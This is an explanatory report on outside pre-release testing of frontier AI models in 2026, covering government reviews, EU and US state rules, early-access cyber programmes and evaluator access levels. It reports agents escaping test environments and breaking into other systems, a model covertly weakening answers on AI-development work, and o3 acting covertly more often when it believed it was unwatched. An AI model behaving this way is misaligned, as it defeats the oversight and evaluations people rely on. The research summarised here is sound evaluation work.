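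The request formally changed only the order of testing, but outside testers had so little time before a launch that even a short American review could leave Britain with none.

Anthropic appears to have complied with the American request, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. It had not given UK AISI its Mythos 5.1 model, as the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee earlier in September, before the request became public. The request may explain the decision, but Anthropic's stated reason was that the model was available only to a set of US organisations.

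OpenAI's response is less clear. UK AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, and OpenAI declined to comment on the request. Kelly (2026) wrote in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that the institute would not get the new models from either company, but relied on reports of what the White House had asked for, which don't establish what OpenAI did with GPT-6 Sol and Luna.

The restriction did not last long. In October, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that UK AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* notes that the announcement did not name them all. On 11 October, the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its request, leaving developers free to give Britain early access. The White House and the two companies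 did not immediately comment, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

Better evidence came from UK AISI's own *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), which reported results from a pre-release version of Anthropic's Mythos 5.2, the successor to the model the institute had been unable to test. Narayan remained cautious, saying that a country reliant on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". Anyone planning to rely on a British test would benefit from finding out early whether the American review has to come first.

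### When Europe requires an outside evaluation

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce their "systemic risks", meaning risks large enough to affect the public or the economy across the EU. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The requirement to use outside evaluators comes from the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025, not from the Act itself. Companies that sign the code can use it to show that they comply with the Act.

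Signatories to the Code promise that qualified, independent outside evaluators, as well as their own staff, will test the model for each systemic risk. These risks always include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The testing is part of a risk assessment that the company must finish before putting the model on the European market, and the Code suggests allowing at least 20 business days for most evaluations.

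There are two exceptions. Under one, a company needs no outside evaluation of a risk if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through the process or otherwise qualifies as a safe reference. The company must have no good reason to expect new routes to harm, and the new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks and have no known difference in design or safeguards that would increase the risk. A smaller, weaker version of an existing model could well qualify, but a new flagship would struggle to, at least for risks where it scored higher on the relevant benchmarks.

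The other exception is for a company that can't find a qualified evaluator. The company must have started looking early, for example with a public call, and must take the missing evaluation into account when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. This exception could matter a good deal because few organisations can do the work. It also lets the company judge who is qualified, at least at first.

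OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the Code in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined to sign. A company that does not sign must still obey the Act and show in some other way that its evaluations are adequate.

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to enforce these duties. It can demand documents and evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, with access through an API or to the source code. It can also require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer can release a model without the Commission's approval, but must have an evaluation that will withstand scrutiny if the Commission later asks to see it.

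### California, New York and Illinois

American states have gone further than Congress, but only Illinois makes outside assessment compulsory.

| Law | Takes effect | Outside assessment of frontier developers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Not required, but developers must disclose how far they use outside evaluators |
| California, SB 813 and AB 1405 | In stages, with auditor registration by January 2029 | Not required, but the laws regulate who may do it |
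| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | No yearly audit required |
| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2027 | Yearly independent audit from 2028 |

A yearly audit is not a test of each model before release, since a developer may launch several models between two audits.

California has started by regulating auditors. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 in September 2026 to stop AI companies from being the only judges of their own technology, as CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* reports. Anyone who audits an AI system for compliance with state law will have to register. Auditors may not review their own earlier work or have a financial or other interest that could impair their judgement, and they must keep their reports for at least ten years. They also can't assign someone to an audit who was responsible for the same matter at the audited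 company in the previous 12 months. That last rule could be awkward because people often move between developers and evaluators.

Some auditors can apply to California for a credential as "independent verification organisations". Developers don't have to use them, but an audit can help limit a developer's liability for harm, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. This gives developers a financial reason to ask for one.

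California may go much further. Nine days after signing the laws, Newsom ordered officials to implement them faster and gave a group of experts two months to recommend changes. Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI "Kill Switch"* (2026) lists the proposals under consideration, which include requiring frontier developers to host a verification organisation on site. The organisation would also check companies' safety frameworks and regularly test an emergency shutoff for their models. Most of the proposals would need new legislation.

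### Should testing be compulsory?

Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three federal proposals, the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would also require approval before the release of an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies.

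Supporters of compulsory testing compare AI to other dangerous products. As Sanger (2026) points out in *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model*, drug companies can't approve their own medicines, and Boeing can't certify its own aircraft. The voluntary approach has also been tried. Many of the same companies made similar promises to President Biden in 2023, but in the summer of 2026 their agents still escaped from test environments and broke into other companies' systems. Developers discovered nearly all of these cases afterwards. Ben Buchanan, who helped write the 2023 pledge, says those who drafted it already knew that promises would not be enough.

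The comparison with aircraft is weaker than it looks, because engineers agree on how to establish that an aircraft is safe, and no such agreement exists for frontier models. But the record of the summer is hard to dismiss. A voluntary scheme also has the least effect on the developers who worry people most, because a careless company can decline to join. Z.ai released GLM-5 without commissioning outside testing, and broke no promise to CAISI by doing so.

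The main argument against compulsion is that rules written in advance would be too rigid for a technology that changes every few months. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* prefers the White House Accord, which lets companies choose an auditor without waiting for the government to license one. It argues that the accord's promises may still be enforceable, because the Federal Trade Commission could act against a company that breaks a public commitment. That is possible, but the accord is so general that a company could keep its word by doing very little.

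Opponents can also argue that a compulsory review by an office with $10 million a year and no permanent leader could hold up safe models and still miss dangerous ones. Officials who can block a release can also favour one company over another, and the president's critics already worry about political influence on CAISI. These are strong objections to giving today's CAISI a veto, but much weaker objections to testing by a well-funded body with published criteria and a right of appeal.

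Some of the demand for a law comes from the industry. In its statement on the Fable directive, Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. The company has reason to prefer a published rule, since it lost its best product for more than two weeks because of a letter.

Much of the dispute is about whether developers should need approval to release a model. A law could require them to give qualified testers early access, and protect the testers' right to report, without requiring permission to launch. This would cover companies that stay out of voluntary testing, and it would be less work for the government than licensing. But a developer could still release a model after a bad result, so anyone who thinks a single release could be catastrophic will still want a veto.

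## Early access for customers and trusted partners

Selected customers often get a new model days or weeks before everyone else, under one of three arrangements. In a commercial preview, the developer lets them try a model it is about to sell to the public. In a restricted release, the developer holds a model back because people could misuse it to do serious damage, and gives it to organisations that can use it for defence. With identity-checked access, customers who verify their identity can use abilities that the developer blocks for others, though the ordinary model may already be on sale.

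A commercial preview ends when the model launches, while identity checks are meant to last. A restricted release may end within two weeks or continue indefinitely, so a company should ask how long it will last before building on the model.

### What developers want in return

Commercial previews get little publicity before launch. In July 2026, Google mentioned that partners were testing Gemini 3.5 Pro, according to Constellation Research's *Google launches new Gemini model trio, teases Gemini 4*. Early access can also be a sales incentive. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic are giving away millions in computing power* reports that Google Cloud offers startups up to $500,000 in credits, early access to Gemini models and occasional access to Google DeepMind's engineers. Cloud providers hope startups will build on their systems early and then find it hard to leave.

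Developers also want feedback that they can't easily get from their own staff. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) warned early users that the company's filters might block or delay legitimate work, and said the company wanted to learn how often this happened. Red teamers are poorly placed to measure this because they spend their time trying to misuse the model.

Customers' test results also help the developer improve and sell the model. If the model is good at hacking, the developer may instead give partners early access so they can find and fix flaws in widely used software.

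### Project Glasswing

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026 to give selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview for defensive security work. Nolan (2026) reported that Anthropic was concerned the model could make large AI-driven cyberattacks more likely. The launch partners were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access.

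Access was by invitation only. A writer for the AI vendor WaveSpeed spent about forty minutes looking for a way to apply and found only a line to that effect in Anthropic's documentation.

The preview model cost $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, compared with $5 and $30 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol a few months later. In *Claude Project Glasswing*, Anthropic committed up to $100 million in credits to cover use during the preview. In return, partners used the model on their defences. Anthropic promised to share the lessons with the rest of the industry.

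In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. The main criterion, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), is that a successful attack on the organisation's code could be catastrophic. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. New partners also had to meet its security requirements. The criteria are sensible, but Anthropic applies them itself, and outsiders can't see which organisations it turned down.

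By then, the first partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Anthropic acknowledged that the bottleneck had moved to checking, reporting and patching them. The number of flaws found is therefore a poor measure of how much safer the software has become. A company joining such a programme needs people ready to fix the flaws it finds.

Glasswing had no published end date. On 2 June, Anthropic wrote that it did not have safeguards strong enough for a general release of Mythos-level abilities, and that it knew of no other developer that did. Within ten days it had put Fable 5 on general sale with new safeguards, while keeping Mythos 5 for vetted partners. After the government forced both models offline, Anthropic restored access to Mythos 5 for some US organisations, according to its *Claude Mythos 5.2*. The next version, Mythos 5.1, again went only to a small vetted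 group. A place in the programme therefore did not guarantee access to later models, especially for partners outside the United States.

### Twenty partners for GPT-5.6 Sol

The limited preview of GPT-5.6 Sol, which the government had requested, began on 26 June. About 20 partners got access, and the government approved each one individually, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI releases its most powerful AI model to just 20 partners* (2026). OpenAI described the process to Roytburg and Nolan as sharing names and getting feedback. It expected the list to grow the following week.

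The criteria for choosing partners were never made clear. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* points out that OpenAI did not disclose the partners' names or the kinds of organisations they were. Outsiders therefore could not judge whether the partners belonged on the list, as they can judge whether a hospital supplier belongs in Glasswing.

OpenAI's safety rules did not require the restriction. The model found flaws in the browsers Chromium and Firefox but did not build a complete working attack without human help under the conditions tested. OpenAI therefore placed it below its "Critical" threshold for hacking. The company accepted the delay because it thought doing so was the best way to reach a broad release while the government was still developing its review process under Executive Order 14409.

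The preview lasted 13 days. The Commerce Department approved a public launch after CAISI ran more tests, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 launches Thursday after a delay forced by the U.S. government*. OpenAI began the general rollout on 9 July (Quartz, 2026).

### Gemini 4 Carbon and the Fairwind Program

Google had a partner programme before it needed one for Gemini 4 Carbon. *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* (Flynn, 2026) announced the Fairwind Program on 2 September with more than 650 partners. The programme gives priority to governments, operators of critical infrastructure and companies whose technology many others depend on.

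Google checks applicants' security history and record of ethical conduct. Partners may give access only to their internal security teams, must use a sign-in method that resists phishing, and must track which employees use the model. They can't share or resell access. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* tells organisations to apply through their Google Cloud account team, which makes the process easier for companies that already buy from Google.

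On 28 October, Google gave a select group of cybersecurity experts access to Carbon and planned to add Fairwind partners in stages. Mediafax's *Google lansează Gemini 4 Carbon* explains that Google wanted to assess protections against misuse as access grew. Hindustan Times' *Google Gemini 4 Carbon is now available, but only for top-tier subscribers* reports that less than two weeks later, the company opened Carbon to subscribers on its most expensive consumer plan and to paying API customers. It also offered 10,000 scientists six months of free use, according to Engadget's *Google's Gemini 4 Carbon is now widely available around the world*.

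Flynn calls the head start an "adaptation window", in which defenders can strengthen their systems before attackers get the same abilities. Less than two weeks is a short window, given that Glasswing's partners were still struggling to patch their flaws after two months. Google says its CodeMender agent can write and verify a patch in minutes. That would help, but an organisation still has to review the patch and install it on systems that people are using.

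### Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber as a pilot in February 2026, alongside its GPT-5.3-Codex model. A code owner and an attacker may use identical words to ask a model to find vulnerabilities, so filters strict enough to stop the attacker also hinder the owner. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) therefore proposed checking the person as well as the request. Individuals could verify their identity, and security teams that needed more access could ask to join an invitation-only tier.

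In April, OpenAI began expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. The highest tiers could use GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version fine-tuned to refuse fewer security requests. Defenders had been complaining of high refusal rates across frontier models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). In August, OpenAI reorganised the programme into two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red.

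The Blue tier removes the filters around GPT-5.6 Sol but leaves the model's own refusal training in place. The Red tier adds GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version with further training for security work. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports that the ordinary Sol completed 1.5% of advanced requests, such as building a chain of exploits or getting around a login, compared with 2.0% for Sol with Blue access and 95.0% for GPT-5.6-Cyber.

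Removing the filters therefore made almost no difference to the riskiest requests. Blue may still help a lot with routine defensive work, which this test did not measure, but professional exploit developers need Red.

An individual applicant needs a paid plan, a physical security key and an identity check that includes a government ID, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. OpenAI rejects applicants under 18 and does not offer the programme in every region. On its Daybreak help page, OpenAI apologises for a technical fault in verification, after which it removed access from some Blue users and asked them to apply again.

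Organisations apply separately and accept stricter terms than most software contracts contain. Under OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber Participant Addendum*, a company may use its access only for authorised defensive work by its own staff, and may not resell it without written consent. OpenAI can suspend access at its sole discretion, without a refund. If someone misuses the company's credentials and a third party claims damages, the company must cover OpenAI's costs, and the usual limits on the company's liability don't apply.

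Approval for one model does not always extend to another. By November 2026, Blue users got fewer refusals from GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but the standard safeguards still applied to GPT-6 Astra unless the user had Red. Even Red organisations needed separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber.

### How to test a preview

A company with early access should test the model on a private set of tasks that resemble its daily work, including some that its current model gets wrong. It should set a clear rule for what counts as success before seeing any answers. If the tasks contain confidential material, it should also check what the developer stores. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) says that access to its more permissive models may come with limits on zero data retention.

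The company should compare the preview model with the model it uses now, on the same tasks and with the same tools. Staff should also put the same effort into getting good results from each. If they spend a week improving the prompts for the preview model but don't change the prompts for the current one, part of any improvement will come from the prompts.

Models can give different answers to the same question, so each task needs several runs. OpenAI used five when it tested Sol on ExploitBench, a hacking benchmark. The company should separately record requests that the safeguards blocked and tasks that the model tried and failed, because the developer may adjust the safeguards before launch.

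A customer testing a preview also has to check which model and settings produced each reply. In OpenAI's API, a request to GPT-6.1 Terra that leaves out the Daybreak setting runs with standard safeguards, even if the customer has approval for Red. An ordinary reply doesn't confirm that the setting is on. OpenAI's safety system may also send some requests to a fallback model. A tester who doesn't log the settings and any routing messages could mistake another model's answers for the preview's.

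Speed and price can change after early testing. OpenAI ran one of Sol's hacking tests on an early version of its API that was faster than the public one, and had to adjust the times afterwards. Carbon launched at an introductory price of $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, which is due to double when the offer ends, according to Hindustan Times' *Two weeks, a new AI frontier*. A company should therefore repeat the whole test on the version it can buy.

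An invented example shows how much a retest can matter. A company has a model try to resolve 100 invoice disputes, five times each. Its staff finish whatever the model can't, at $5 per dispute.

| Invented figures, per 100 disputes | Current model | Preview | Version on sale |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Resolved, average of five runs | 71 | 78 | 75 |
| Worst and best run | 68 and 74 | 75 and 81 | 71 and 78 |
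| Typical time per dispute | 40 seconds | 22 seconds | 36 seconds |
| Cost of the model | $20 | $24 | $48 |
| Cost of staff finishing the rest | $145 | $110 | $125 |
| Total cost | $165 | $134 | $173 |

Switching would save the company $31 per 100 disputes based on the preview's figures, but would lose it $8 based on the released version's, because the released model costs twice as much and resolves slightly fewer disputes. The company might still switch if faster answers were worth $8 per 100 disputes, but the released version has also lost most of the preview's speed advantage.

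The extra runs show how much the model varies on these 100 disputes, but not whether the disputes are typical. A difference of four between the current model and the released version could easily come from which disputes the company happened to pick. Before making an expensive decision, the company should add more disputes and look at those where the two models disagree.

### Why published early results can mislead

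Developers often publish early customers' results at launch. Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 page has a dozen quotations from such customers, all favourable. Some describe serious tests. One customer tried the model on more than 200 synthetic medical charts and said it was now checking the results on real records. Another reported that the model was 1.5 times as fast as comparable models, at a quarter of the cost per task.

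But Google chose whom to quote, so the page could look the same even if most of the companies that tried the model had been disappointed. The quotations also leave out much of what a buyer would need to know. For example, the software company Box reported a 14% improvement in accuracy over Gemini 3.1 Pro, but didn't say whether this meant 14 percentage points or how much the result varied between runs.

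An endorsement can leave out a model's important weaknesses. In OpenAI's announcement of GPT-5.6-Cyber, the technology chief of the security firm SpecterOps said the model had taken less than a day to do a job that earlier models had failed to do in weeks of on-and-off attempts. That may well be true, but OpenAI also reported that the model was worse than the ordinary Sol at finding vulnerabilities and writing them up, possibly because its reports were sometimes too short. This result would be more useful than the endorsement to a security team choosing between the two models.

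Private testing can also distort public leaderboards, even though they look more objective. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) examined Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site uses a statistical method, the Bradley-Terry model, to turn the votes into scores. Developers could enter several private variants of a model, see how each one scored, and publish only the best. Only a handful of developers knew they could do this.

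In the study's simulation, the best score from 20 private variants was about 50 points higher on average than the score with no private testing. On the usual scale for such ratings, a 50-point lead means winning about 57% of direct comparisons, so the gain could easily change a model's rank.

Part of such a gain can be luck. Suppose 20 variants are equally good, but chance in the voting spreads their scores around the true value. The highest of the 20 scores will, on average, be almost two standard deviations too high. A developer that publishes this score overstates the model's quality, even though it did not cheat in any single test.

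Trying several variants and selling the best one is ordinary product development, which is a reasonable defence of private testing. Variants often differ in quality, and when they do, some of the higher score is real. A simulation can show how much this selection might raise a score, but not how much of a particular developer's score came from luck. The leaderboard could settle this by publishing how many variants each developer tried and scoring the released model only on votes cast after the developer chose it. A customer who tries 20 prompts on a preview and reports the best score can inflate the result in the same way. Choosing the prompt on one set of tasks and measuring the model on another avoids this.

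### The customers who have to wait

Early access can give companies an advantage over their competitors. CrowdStrike, which sells security services, had early access to frontier models through both Glasswing and Fairwind. Smaller rivals that weren't invited had to wait or use weaker models. Bans on resale reduce this advantage only a little, since a security firm can still win clients with the flaws it finds first.

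The complaint is stronger when a government helps choose the customers. Roytburg and Nolan report that critics warned officials could use an informal system to discriminate between companies. OpenAI itself objected that the Sol preview kept the best tools from businesses, developers and defenders who needed them.

Developers still have good reasons to stage access. Fixing a flaw in Linux or a major browser protects people with no connection to Glasswing, so it makes sense to start with the organisations that maintain such software. The head start is also temporary, since Anthropic expected in June 2026 that many other companies would have models as capable as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. Releasing the model to everyone at once would have been fairer to competitors, but attackers would have got it at the same time as defenders.

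This justifies a short delay if the developer publishes its reason and sets access criteria that any company can try to meet. Glasswing and Fairwind come fairly close to having such criteria. The Sol preview was brief but did not come close. A purely commercial preview has no such public benefit, so a company left out of one can fairly regard it as a favour to a competitor.

OpenAI tried to answer the fairness complaint with Trusted Access for Cyber. It argued in April that nobody should centrally decide "who gets to defend themselves", and promised clear, objective criteria that would depend less on individual judgement. Small teams and individuals whom Anthropic would probably never have invited could now apply. But when an individual applicant fails the identity check, OpenAI's support staff can't override the decision or give details of the checks.

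## Choosing the model version, depth of access and testing time

Before an outside test begins, the developer and the evaluator have to agree on which version of the model to test, how much of its inner workings the evaluator can examine, and how long the work can take. These choices limit what the evaluator can learn. An evaluator who has only a week with a heavily filtered model won't discover the most it can do, even with excellent test questions.

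### Which version to test

An evaluator often needs more than one version of a model. METR received the final checkpoint of GPT-5.6 Sol, a "railfree" version without the usual restrictions, and access to the raw chain of thought. It could therefore test both the product and any abilities that refusals might hide. OpenAI also supplied a guide to setting up its own coding scaffold, which can spare an evaluator from rushing to build a weaker one.

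Early checkpoints are useful because some tests take too long to run in the last days before a launch. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5, the company ran its slowest biological tests on an earlier helpful-only snapshot. These included expert red teaming and uplift trials, which measure how much a model improves people's performance on a task. Anthropic then compared the snapshot's scores on automated tests with the released model's and concluded that the two performed equally well. An outside evaluator can also run the slow tests early and repeat the quick ones on the release candidate. Matching scores are reassuring, but they can't rule out differences that the quick tests don't measure.

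Some snapshots of Opus 4.5 did better on questions about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and others did better on hacking or autonomy. For its assessment of dangerous capabilities, Anthropic used the highest score that any snapshot achieved. This is cautious when the aim is to rule out a danger. But the combined scores may not describe any single model, so they would be a poor guide for a buyer.

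### The o3 that ARC Prize tested and the o3 that people got

In December 2024, the non-profit ARC Prize tested a preview of OpenAI's o3 on ARC-AGI-1, a set of abstract reasoning puzzles. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*, the preview scored 75.7% within the leaderboard's $10,000 limit on computing costs, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing. Earlier that year, GPT-4o had scored 5%.

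OpenAI released o3 the following April, and ARC Prize tested it again. The released model scored 41% at its low reasoning setting and 53% at medium. At medium, it returned answers to 93 of the 100 puzzles, and ARC Prize marked the other seven wrong, but solving all seven would have raised its score only to 60%. At the high setting, it answered 37 puzzles and got 82% of them right. ARC Prize left that result off its leaderboard because the answers that came back first were more likely to be correct.

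OpenAI confirmed that the released o3 was a different model from the preview. It could handle images, and OpenAI had tuned it for chat and use in products. It also couldn't use as much computing per answer. The preview's training had included 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset, whereas OpenAI said it had not directly trained the released model on the puzzles. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) lists these differences, but the scores can't show how much each one mattered because the models differed in all these ways at once.

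The December figures were accurate, but they came from a model and a computing budget that customers never got. ARC Prize added a note to its original post and published the new scores four months after the first figures began circulating. An evaluator who publishes a pre-release result should therefore name the checkpoint and the computing budget, and plan to retest the released model.

### Why a released model can be unfit for a capability test

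Testing the version on sale avoids this mismatch, but its filters can complicate scoring, as evaluators found with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. In Anthropic's apps, the weaker Opus 4.8 answered the prompts that Fable's filters flagged, and the coding tool Claude Code recorded the switch in a separate log entry rather than in the answer. The API refused flagged prompts unless the evaluator had chosen to retry them on Opus 4.8. Evaluators had to decide whether to score refusals as failures or include Opus 4.8's answers in Fable's score.

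*Claude's Benchmark Problems* shows how much this choice could matter. The testing company Vals AI gave Fable 93.18% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, when Opus 4.8 answered the flagged questions. Counting refusals as failures lowered the score to 55.56% and moved Fable from second place to 94th. The same change lowered Fable's score on Vals AI's overall index by only 0.22 points, so anyone who looked only at the index would have missed the drop on GPQA Diamond.

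Leaving out the flagged questions doesn't solve the problem either, because they may differ from the rest. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, Fable passed 22.8% of the tasks it did alone, while the pass rate was 17.6% on tasks where Opus 4.8 took over. The gap may be due partly to the weaker model and partly to harder tasks, but the two pass rates alone don't show how much each contributed. Early access didn't help by itself. The testing firm Artificial Analysis had Fable before its launch and still saw Opus 4.8 take over on about 8% of tasks.

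One restriction was harder to deal with because users couldn't see it. When the system detected work on developing frontier language models, such as building training infrastructure, Fable gave a deliberately weakened answer. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports Anthropic's estimate that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. But an evaluator measuring whether the model can speed up AI research might send almost only such requests, and would record a low score without seeing any refusals that explained it.

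Anthropic had disclosed the restriction in a 319-page system card, and *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the passage. A day after the launch, the company apologised and said it would make the restriction visible. In a statement Willison also quotes, it said that visible safeguards take longer to make robust because people can probe them. It said invisible ones could be narrower, which let it launch quickly with few false alarms.

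*Claude's Benchmark Problems* argues that testing Fable without its filters wouldn't settle the question of its ability, because the public can't use that version. This objection is a good one for a buyer but weaker for someone assessing danger, because filters can fail and Anthropic gave trusted partners the same model, under the name Mythos 5, with the relevant safeguards lifted.

Fable's terms also let Anthropic keep prompts and answers for 30 days. ARC Prize declined to run its verified tests, to avoid exposing its private questions. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) argues that current methods of outside testing do too little to protect both sides' secrets, particularly the evaluator's.

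### What each depth of access can find

In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues published a taxonomy of access because evaluators and developers had no common way to describe it. The taxonomy separates access to the model, information about the model and testing time. It counts helpful-only versions and the raw chain of thought as black-box access, because the evaluator still sees only text that the model produces.

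| Access to the model | What the evaluator can use | What it can find | What it exposes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None before release | The public version only | Nothing in time to affect the launch | Almost nothing |
| Black-box | Prompts and answers, sometimes with checkpoints, a helpful-only version, the raw chain of thought and a switch for the filters | Dangerous abilities, jailbreaks and unsafe tendencies that show up in the text | Little of the model's design, though a helpful-only version could assist an attacker |
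| Grey-box | Probabilities of possible next words, some internal activity, the filters' responses, and fine-tuning on the evaluator's data | Rare behaviour, abilities that safety training hides, and weak spots in the filters | Clues to the model's size and architecture, and working ways around its safeguards |
| White-box | All internal activity, the filters themselves, and fine-tuning towards any goal the evaluator sets | Hidden abilities and internal signs of deception that the text doesn't show | Details that could help someone reconstruct parts of the model |

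Grey-box access helps, for example, by giving evaluators log-probabilities, which are the logarithms of the probabilities that a model assigns to each possible next token. With black-box access, an evaluator has to estimate how often a model gives a harmful answer by asking many times. If the true rate is 1 in 10,000, then 1,000 attempts will produce no harmful answer about 90% of the time. With log-probabilities, the evaluator can calculate the chance of a particular answer by adding up the values for its tokens. This works best for short, fixed answers, because a long harmful reply can be worded in many ways.

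A model's token scores can also reveal trade secrets. The model calculates scores for many thousands of tokens from a much shorter list of internal numbers. Someone who collects enough scores can work out the list's length, which is a clue to the model's size.

White-box access adds the model's full activations (the numbers the network computes as it processes text) and its gradients, which show how small changes to the network would change the result. An evaluator can look for a pattern of activations associated with lying, or change the activations and see whether the model behaves differently. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box methods on a closed frontier model. Their evidence that these methods are useful comes mainly from models with public weights.

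Information about the model can be equally important. The taxonomy divides this information into four types, and a developer can share each in minimal, substantial or comprehensive form.

| Information | Range, from minimal to comprehensive | What it helps the evaluator do | What it exposes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training data | From lists of included and excluded topics to a full breakdown and controlled searches | Predict what dangerous knowledge the model may have | Methods of selecting data that rivals could copy |
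| Deployment settings | From the model's standing instructions and tools to the design of its scaffold | Tell a lack of ability from an instruction not to answer | Product designs, and details useful to attackers |
| The developer's own tests | From yes-or-no assurances to full reports and transcripts | Check the company's claims and find gaps in its testing | Hazardous details, for example about pathogens |
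| Safeguards | From a list of measures to filter thresholds and safety training data | Aim attacks at likely weak points | Ways past the filters |

A yes-or-no assurance can give an evaluator very little information. For example, OpenAI once confirmed to METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. This exchange would have alerted METR to a serious conflict if there had been one, but it gave METR no way to check the internal results.

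Deeper access can partly make up for a short testing period, because an evaluator with log-probabilities needs fewer repeated runs. Extra documents are less useful in a short test because evaluators don't have time to read them. Some gaps in access remain whatever else the developer provides. For example, a backdoor (behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a secret trigger) is very hard to find with black-box access, even for an evaluator who has the entire training dataset.

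### Access levels AL1 to AL3

Charnock and colleagues combine these forms of access into three levels.

| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model | Black-box, including checkpoints, helpful-only versions, the raw chain of thought and a switch for the filters | Adds fine-tuning, log-probabilities, control over how the model picks words, and the filters' responses | Adds activations, gradients, custom training goals and full use of the filters |
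| Information | Mostly minimal, but substantial on safeguards | Adds the settings used to run the model and a detailed account of the developer's test methods | Adds a breakdown of the training data, full test reports and filter thresholds |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Suitable for | A minor update or a low-risk model | A large jump in ability | A step change in ability, or a release decision that depends on the results |

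The EU's Code of Practice requires "appropriate" access for outside evaluators, which can mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. Charnock and colleagues match these standards to AL1, AL2 and AL3 respectively. This is their unofficial interpretation, and they acknowledge that the Code leaves room for disagreement.

They consider AL2 clearly within developers' reach, and parts of it have precedents. OpenAI has offered fine-tuning on custom data, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have given UK AISI and CAISI several versions of their safeguards, along with details of their design. An evaluator can cite these cases when asking for similar access. An evaluator doesn't need the same level of access in every respect, so a team testing hacking ability might ask for fine-tuning without asking for details of the training data.

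### Apollo Research's case for white-box access

Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with the auditing organisation AVERI, argues that black-box tests may soon be unable to support rigorous claims about loss of control. A model that is aware of being evaluated could behave better in tests than in ordinary use, without leaving any sign of this in its chain of thought. Anthropic examined the internal activity of Claude Mythos Preview and found unspoken evaluation awareness at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for awareness that the model put into words.

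Apollo Research also cites an experiment that it ran with OpenAI on o3. The researchers edited the model's reasoning, which an ordinary API doesn't allow, and measured how often the model then acted covertly, for example by secretly breaking a rule. Removing remarks about being tested raised the rate from 13.2% to 24.2%, while inserting such remarks lowered it from 24.5% to 18.6%. The rate moved as expected in both directions, so the model's belief that it was being tested probably affected its behaviour. The exact sizes of the effects are less certain because edited reasoning may be unlike anything the model would write itself.

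Apollo Research asks for access to the model's raw chain of thought and activations, the ability to fine-tune it, and versions with fewer safeguards. Some developers can also use steering inside the model to suppress its evaluation awareness, and Apollo Research wants outside evaluators to be able to do the same. More generally, it wants outside evaluators to have whatever access the developer's own testers used, unless the developer can show that the outside evaluators don't need it.

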